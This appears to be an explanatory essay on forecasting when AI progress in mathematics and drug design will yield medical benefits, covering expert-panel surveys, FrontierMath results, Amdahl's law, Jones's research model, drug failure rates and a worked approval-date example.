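Extending a trend in test scores works only once the scores have begun to rise. In 2025, Epoch AI said AI had shown little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. It thought AI might do this before 2030 but had no trend to extend, so the method could not predict an important advance. By July 2026, AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

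Epoch AI also judged what might stop researchers from using AI in each field. The table puts its ratings into words.

| Field | Reliability | Fitting into existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Mathematics | Probably no obstacle | Unclear | No obstacle | Probably no obstacle |
| Predicting molecules | Likely obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle | Likely obstacle |
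| Biology desk research | Possible obstacle | Probably no obstacle | No obstacle | Probably no obstacle |
| Weather | Unclear | No obstacle | Probably no obstacle | Probably no obstacle |

Molecular prediction is rated low because errors are expensive and hard to spot, and collecting more data takes laboratory experiments. Software is rated high because programmers can check it quickly and generate more data easily. These ratings cover only the use of AI in research and forecasting, so clinical trials add further time.

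In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the report, Epoch AI expects few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, because most drugs that will reach the market in 2030 were already in trials when it made the forecast.

The forecast is compatible with approval of AI-designed drugs such as zasocitinib in 2027 or rentosertib in 2030, since their designers used older tools. An exception could arise if a company uses a 2025 AI tool to skip a study or recruit patients faster, because its drug would benefit even if AI had no part in designing it. But Epoch AI's reasoning about newly designed drugs is sound, and nothing that happened in 2026 weakens it.

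### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel started with 339 experts from four groups: computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. None of the four expert groups consists of biologists or drug developers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

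One question was what share of US sales of recently approved drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median answers were 25% from the experts, 45% from the superforecasters and 15% from the public. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said at least 50%. This was the only topic on which the superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did.

The full question also counts "products derived from AI-discovered drugs", according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so a new combination pill containing an AI-discovered drug could count. Because the question is about sales, a few bestsellers could determine the answer. Suppose 100 recently approved drugs earn $50 billion in a year, and AI discovered only one of them, an obesity pill that earns $20 billion. AI's share would be 40%. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how many diseases AI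 will help to treat, and they don't measure how many it will cure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey that asked about health itself, with responses collected between 16 June and 7 July 2026. The panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

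| | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

The difference in deaths is large, but many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term. They blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues argue.

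The life expectancy forecast is surprisingly cautious. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. In the rapid scenario, in which AI develops cancer cures by itself, the experts expect it to rise by 16 years over the equally long period from 2023 to 2100. With slow progress, they expect less than half the historical gain.

Amodei and the panel therefore disagree about how much powerful AI would extend life, as well as when it will arrive. He thinks it could lead to lifespans of 150 years within about a decade, while the panel expects life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 even if AI advances rapidly. Life expectancy is calculated from death rates in a single year, so a treatment that greatly slowed ageing would raise the figure soon after people began to use it, and most of the experts evidently don't expect such a treatment.

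### How far to trust the panel

The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an objection that these figures may not be probabilities. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Someone who was 90% sure that progress would be slow, but expected only 60% of the panel to agree, could have answered 60%. The institute later corrected its wording.

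The forecasts in the table are less affected because they assume a scenario instead of estimating its probability. But a single forecast of deaths in 2050 requires a probability for each scenario, which the 23% and 28% don't provide.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists more general problems with expert surveys: the wording of questions, the choice of participants, and participants' tendency to stick close to a number they have already seen. Asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, helps show who changes their mind in response to evidence.

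### FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize

Drug forecasts for 2040 will take years to test, but two of the panel's 2025 forecasts about mathematics already can be.

The first was about FrontierMath, whose answers a computer can check. According to the institute, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate it by the end of 2030. The institute took saturation to mean that AI could solve, without help, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days.

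In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, up from a best of about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so Astra's score means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones.

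This result isn't exactly what the panel was asked to forecast. Epoch AI has revised FrontierMath since the panel answered, and saturating Tier 4 isn't the same as saturating all 338 problems, although the other 295 are generally easier. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of it, which could have helped its models. Even so, most of the experts were clearly too pessimistic. Epoch AI's trend line was closer, though its date of 2027 was still slightly late.

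The second forecast was about the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Yang–Mills mass gap. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving one by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a flow can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it, and the official statement of the problem allows such a force.

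The event therefore happened more than 13 years before the deadline. A forecast's Brier score is the square of the gap between its probability and the outcome, with an event that happened counted as 1. Lower scores are better. The median forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, and one of 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so the median expert did better than that, while the most doubtful quarter did much worse. The score doesn't measure how early the solution came, which was probably the bigger surprise.

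The wording matters more for a similar question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). A solution counts only if an AI system "operating independently" produces it and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035.

The Navier–Stokes proof clearly meets the panel's condition but may not meet this one. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies seeing. If he is right, it is doubtful that the agents worked independently. Journals can also take more than a year to review a long proof. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what happened in September and still disagree about whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem.

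Other forecasts also proved too cautious. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet that gave AI a 25% chance of writing papers at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. A year later he expected to lose, according to HotAir's *AI progress is medicine and mathematics* (2026).

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

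### Should these milestones bring forward forecasts of cures?

There is a good case for moving these forecasts earlier. Forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics may also be underestimating how soon it will help biologists choose drug targets, which would remove one of the main causes of failed trials. Before the results of September 2026, the panel's median date for AI that outperforms top professionals in nearly all desk work was 2050. If Amodei's 5 to 10 years began in 2050, they would end between 2055 and 2060. If such AI arrived earlier, those dates would move earlier by the same number of years.

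The counterargument is that mathematics is unusually easy for AI to speed up. A computer can check a proof within hours or days, while testing a drug requires patients and takes years. A proof about fluid flow also doesn't show which protein drives Alzheimer's disease. Epoch AI points out that even in mathematics, the consequences of a solution may take years or decades to appear.

The events of 2026 should hardly affect forecasts of new drugs approved by 2030, because most of those drugs are already in trials. They matter more for forecasts about 2040, because a drug on sale by then could enter trials as late as about 2030. That leaves several years for today's AI, or its successors, to find the target and design the molecule. The panel made its 25% forecast for drug sales in 2025, so it would be reasonable to raise it now.

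The panel's two scenarios give a rough idea of how much AI progress should matter for deaths. Suppose someone used to think there was a 20% chance of rapid progress and an 80% chance of slow progress, ignoring anything in between. Their forecast of deaths from the three infectious diseases in 2050 would be:

0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 1,650,000 = 1.42 million

If the news from mathematics raised the panel's estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the forecast would fall to 960,000. This large change depends on the panel being right that rapid AI progress would improve health care in the poorest countries, which no result in mathematics can test.

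## How to estimate a date from a milestone

One way to estimate when a milestone will lead to a benefit is to split the time between them into stages and estimate each one separately. This is useful because experts can disagree by decades about when AI will produce a cure without making clear which assumptions divide them. An estimate made in stages will still be rough, but anyone can see what it depends on and change the parts they disagree with.

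### Six steps

1. Define the outcome clearly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "AI cures Alzheimer's" is too vague. "The FDA approves a drug that slows Alzheimer's and that an AI system designed" is better.
2. List the stages between the milestone and the outcome, including waits such as enrolling patients.
3. Give each stage a duration and a chance of success, starting from the base rates for similar projects.
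4. Decide which stages AI changes and by how much. Leave the others at their base rates.
5. Combine the stages. Add up the durations of stages that follow one another, and where two run side by side, count only the longer one. Multiply the chances of success.
6. State a range instead of a single date, and say what would change it.

The fourth step needs the most care because it is easy to assume that a large speed-up at one stage applies to the whole process.

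### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a computation gets faster, the rest still takes as long as before. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the total time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose early work on a drug, from choosing a target to finishing animal tests, takes 5 years, and trials and approval take 8. The 8 years are at the short end of the usual range, and the 5 years are slightly less than the 5.5 that *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives as typical for preclinical work. If AI speeds up only the early work, f is 5/13, or 38%.

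| Speed of early work | Total time | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 years | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 10.5 years | 1.24 |
| Ten times as fast | 8.5 years | 1.53 |
| Instant | 8 years | 1.63 |

Doubling the speed of a five-year task saves two and a half years. Going from ten times as fast to instant saves only six months, even though it would be a far more impressive technical achievement.

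### Jones's model of AI in research

Amdahl's law describes how long one process takes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models how fast a whole field makes progress for a given budget. He argues that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

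The first two are similar to f and s. Jones measures the third with a number, θ (theta), that determines how to average performance across tasks. If θ is 1, the ordinary average applies, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. If θ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, the harmonic mean applies, and the weakest tasks matter most. In an earlier study, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a median θ of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields.

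How to read a benchmark score depends on which average is used. Suppose an AI system scores 100% on three equally important tasks and 10% on a fourth. Its ordinary average is 77.5%, but its harmonic mean is 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 10), or 31%. The ordinary average is suitable for an exam, but the harmonic mean is a better guide for designing a drug, where one serious failure can ruin the project.

Jones uses the model to estimate how much unlimited machine intelligence could speed up research. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, such as equipment, materials and buildings. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, and θ were −1, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If only half of that work were suitable for AI, because AI can't replace a microscope or a particle accelerator, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

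With the same shares, Amdahl's law gives speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.2. Jones's figures are the squares of these, because in his model researchers can put the money they save toward the remaining tasks. That is realistic when more money would get more of the remaining work done. A drug company can pay for more trial sites, but money can't make a chronic disease progress faster, so Amdahl's lower figures are safer for trials.

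AI speeds up research much more when it also takes over work that people do now. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, progress could be up to four times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half. On these assumptions, even the millions of AI geniuses that Amodei imagines couldn't speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its researchers' tasks had to be done in the physical world.

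Jones suggests applying the model to a particular field by building benchmarks from the tasks needed to achieve a real outcome. PaperBench, for example, tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and divides that work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. A similar benchmark for drug development would have to include recruiting patients and manufacturing the drug, as well as designing the molecule.

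A broad outcome also has more bottlenecks than a narrow one. Jones notes that people depend on many organs and can die if any one of them fails. A forecast of longer lives, unlike a forecast of one new drug, therefore has to cover progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and much else.

### Allowing for failure

Adding up durations gives the date for a drug that succeeds, but most drugs fail. If n candidates each have a chance p of approval, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

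1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n candidates fail. With p = 0.125, the older base rate for drugs entering phase 1, the chance that at least one of six candidates succeeds is 1 − 0.875⁶, or about 55%. With five candidates it would be just under 50%, and reaching 90% would take 18.

Testing the candidates one after another can take a very long time. If each has a probability p of success, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics* (Lo, Ho and colleagues, 2013) assumes that each attempt at an Alzheimer's drug takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success. The average wait is then 20 attempts, or 200 years.

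One study considered a fund that would run 49 programmes at once. If the programmes' results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. The fund would cost $24.5 billion, assuming $500 million per programme.

Drugs that act on the same target tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 25% chance that blocking a certain protein helps patients. If it does, each drug that blocks it has a 50% chance of approval. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each drug therefore has a 12.5% chance of approval, but the chance that at least one of six drugs is approved depends on how many targets they cover.

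| Six candidates | Chance of at least one approval |
|---|---|
| Six different targets | 55% |
| Three targets, two candidates each | 46% |
| One target | 25% |

If they all act on one target, even a thousand candidates couldn't raise the chance above 25%. Candidates can also share other weaknesses. For instance, if one AI system designed them all, they may all have a side effect that the system can't predict.

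To allow for this, Lo and colleagues used scientists' judgement to give each pair of programmes a correlation of between 10% and 80%, then simulated the results. In UCSB's *A Cure for Alzheimer’s Requires a Parallel Team Effort*, Kenneth Kosik, one of the team, said more basic research was needed to find more targets and make the projects less correlated.

The drug industry has this problem too. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, according to Timmerman Report. Anyone using the formula should therefore count separate ideas about the disease rather than drugs, since there may be far fewer ideas.

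### Better tests or more candidates

AI can generate and score far more molecules than chemists can. How much this raises the chance of success depends on predictive validity, which here means the correlation between a molecule's score and how well the molecule would work in patients.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a search for rare good candidates using imperfect tests. In the model, a 0.1 increase in the correlation between test results and how well the candidates actually work often improved outcomes more than testing ten times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many.

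A short calculation shows why. Suppose scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ (rho), and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. A candidate whose score is 1 above average will have a true quality that is, on average, only ρ above it. So if researchers pick the candidate with the best score out of N:

expected quality = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

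The expected highest score rises slowly, from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen candidate.

| Correlation | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.65 | 1.63 | 2.50 | 3.16 |

Screening 100 candidates with a test that has a correlation of 0.65 yields a better drug (1.63) than screening 10,000 with a test that has a correlation of 0.4 (1.54). With 10,000 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as screening a hundred times as many.

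The history of antibiotics fits this result. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues) reports that researchers around 1930 had more success testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals than companies had around 2000 screening about 10 million compounds against chosen bacterial targets. A better test also helped with hepatitis C. Developing drugs that act directly on the virus was impractical until researchers could get its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

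Scannell and Bosley suggest that a gradual loss of good tests helps explain why drug development became so much more expensive between 1950 and 2010, despite better technology. Once a good laboratory model of a disease has led to good drugs, companies have little reason to keep working on that disease, so they move on to diseases with worse models. This hypothesis would explain how new drugs could become more expensive to develop while screening became much cheaper.

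Researchers can rarely measure the correlation because they would need to know how the rejected candidates would have done in patients, and those candidates never reach a trial. Even with suitable data, they would need hundreds of results to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. The model also works better for laboratory research than for clinical trials, where good candidates are no longer rare.

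A date estimate should depend mainly on what the milestone improves. If an AI system scores a million molecules as accurately as older software scored 10,000, it can produce better candidates, but the gain is much smaller than the hundredfold increase suggests. If it correctly predicts the results of trials it hasn't seen, there is a much stronger case for assuming a higher success rate.

A second high score may add little information. Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little connection with results in patients. Adding a similar benchmark could make forecasts worse in the same way.

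### A worked example

Suppose that in January 2027, an AI system reaches a drug-design milestone. Given almost any protein, it can design a molecule that binds tightly to that protein and is ready for animal tests after one or two rounds of laboratory work. We want to forecast when the FDA will first approve a drug that the system designed.

The table gives dates for a project that starts immediately and succeeds. The last column adds three years, which is a guess at how long it takes for half of the eligible patients to start taking the drug.

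| Assumption | Early work | Trials and approval | Approval | Half of patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets faster | 5 years | 8 years | January 2040 | January 2043 |
| Early work takes half as long | 2.5 years | 8 years | Mid-2037 | Mid-2040 |
| Trials and approval get faster too | 2.5 years | 5 years | Mid-2034 | Mid-2037 |

The second row has the most support, because some large drug companies already report cutting the time their early work takes by up to half. The third row requires cutting the time for trials and approval by almost 40%, nearly twice the 20% or so that OpenAI cites. The deeper cut is plausible for a drug with a large, quick effect, but much less plausible for one that has to prevent heart attacks or dementia.

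Each date also needs a range. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 years for early work and 2 years for trials and approval. If delays in the two are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 years

In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, which is 3.2 years here. The date in the first row then becomes a range of roughly late 2036 to early 2043. If a difficult disease slows both stages, the range should be wider.

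So far, the example has assumed success, but the first candidate has only a 12.5% chance of approval once it enters trials. If six projects on different targets all start in January 2027 and each produces a candidate for trials, the chance of at least one approval by January 2040 is 55%, assuming no step gets faster.

Now suppose only one project starts each January. The sixth starts in 2032 and finishes in 2045, so the chance of at least one approval doesn't pass 50% until 2045. That is five years later than if all six had started together, although each project takes just as long.

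### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from this case of one project a year and changes one assumption at a time. It shows when the chance of at least one approval passes 50% and 75%.

| Change | Passes 50% | Passes 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2045 | January 2050 |
| Early work takes 2.5 years instead of 5 | Mid-2042 | Mid-2047 |
| Trials and approval take 5 years instead of 8 | January 2042 | January 2047 |
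| Two projects start each year | January 2042 | January 2045 |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles, from 36% to 72% | January 2042 | January 2044 |
| All projects share one target | Never | Never |

The last row uses the earlier example of a target with a 25% chance of being right. Real researchers would switch to another target after enough failures, but they could lose many years first. The most important factor is therefore whether the projects test different ideas.

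Among the other changes, doubling the phase 2 success rate brings the 75% date forward the most, by six years. Starting twice as many projects has almost the same effect but requires twice as many trials. Faster work brings both dates forward by only two and a half or three years, because the early candidates are still just as likely to fail.

The estimated date also depends on the base rate. Using the newer success rate of 6.7% instead of 12.5% moves the 50% date from 2045 to about 2050.

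*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) also found through modeling, as Shaywitz and co-authors later did, that clinical success rates matter more than speed or cost.

The earliest possible date depends mainly on how long trials take, so trial length is the main thing to check when asking whether something could happen by 2035. Success rates and the number of separate targets matter more when estimating the date by which it will probably have happened.

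If early work takes half as long and there is one project a year, a first approval would be more likely than not by mid-2042, and could come in mid-2037 if the first candidate succeeds. Wide use would take about three more years. These estimates don't account for uncertainty about how long each stage takes.

### What should change the estimate

Some news justifies changing one of the inputs, and some doesn't.

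| Observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| Drugs against AI-chosen targets often pass phase 2 | Raise the phase 2 success rate |
| The median time from first human dose to approval falls well below eight years | Shorten trials and approval |
| A regulator accepts a faster endpoint for the disease | Shorten trials for that disease |
| More new targets enter trials each year | Raise the number of independent candidates |
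| A laboratory test correctly predicts new trial results | Raise the success rate of drugs chosen with it |
| AI sets another record on a similar molecule-design benchmark | Nothing, or slightly shorten early work |

A few good results shouldn't change the estimated success rate much. If AI had no effect and the true phase 2 success rate were 36%, at least six out of ten drugs would still pass 11% of the time. The chance of at least 12 out of 20 passing is only about 2.5%, so a 60% success rate in the larger group would be much stronger evidence that AI helps.

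Shaywitz notes in Timmerman Report that the number of drugs in development nearly doubled in the decade to 2024, while the number of new targets added each year fell sharply. If AI begins to reverse that decline, we should see it years before the first approvals.

### Could AI replace whole stages?

The method treats the list of stages as fixed. A very capable AI might remove some of them, for example by simulating the human body so well that companies could skip phase 2 trials. The estimated date would then be too late, because it only accounts for today's stages getting faster.

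This objection is right in some fields. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) points out that almost every stage of software development happens on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check the proof. An estimate of the date of the Navier–Stokes solution based on how long human mathematicians usually take would have been much too late.

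Physical fields could change too. Epoch AI expects that as digital research speeds ahead, people will have stronger incentives and more resources to overcome the remaining physical bottlenecks.

But removing a stage would add another, at least the first time, because researchers would have to check the simulation against results in patients before relying on it, as they do with surrogate endpoints.

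Suppose researchers build a simulator in January 2027 and need five years of trial results to show that it can replace phase 2. A drug that begins five years of early work that same month would enter trials in January 2032, just in time to benefit. Skipping phase 2 would save the usual 27 months and bring approval forward from January 2040 to October 2037. If AI instead halved the early work, the drug would reach phase 2 around the end of 2030, too soon to use the simulator. It would still be approved in mid-2037, slightly earlier than with the simulator alone.

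Once validated, the simulator would help later drugs more. Companies could use it to reject bad candidates before spending years on them, which would raise the success rate as well as save time.

Past experience gives some reason to be cautious about replacing stages. Hill and Stein found that laboratory work on protein structures didn't decline after AlphaFold2. Discussing Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the research. Jones notes that new tools can also create new work for people.

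None of these earlier tools could plan and run research by itself, so they are only a partial guide to what more capable AI will do. To account for the objection, a forecaster can add a scenario in which a stage disappears, assign it a probability, and include the time needed to validate whatever replaces that stage.
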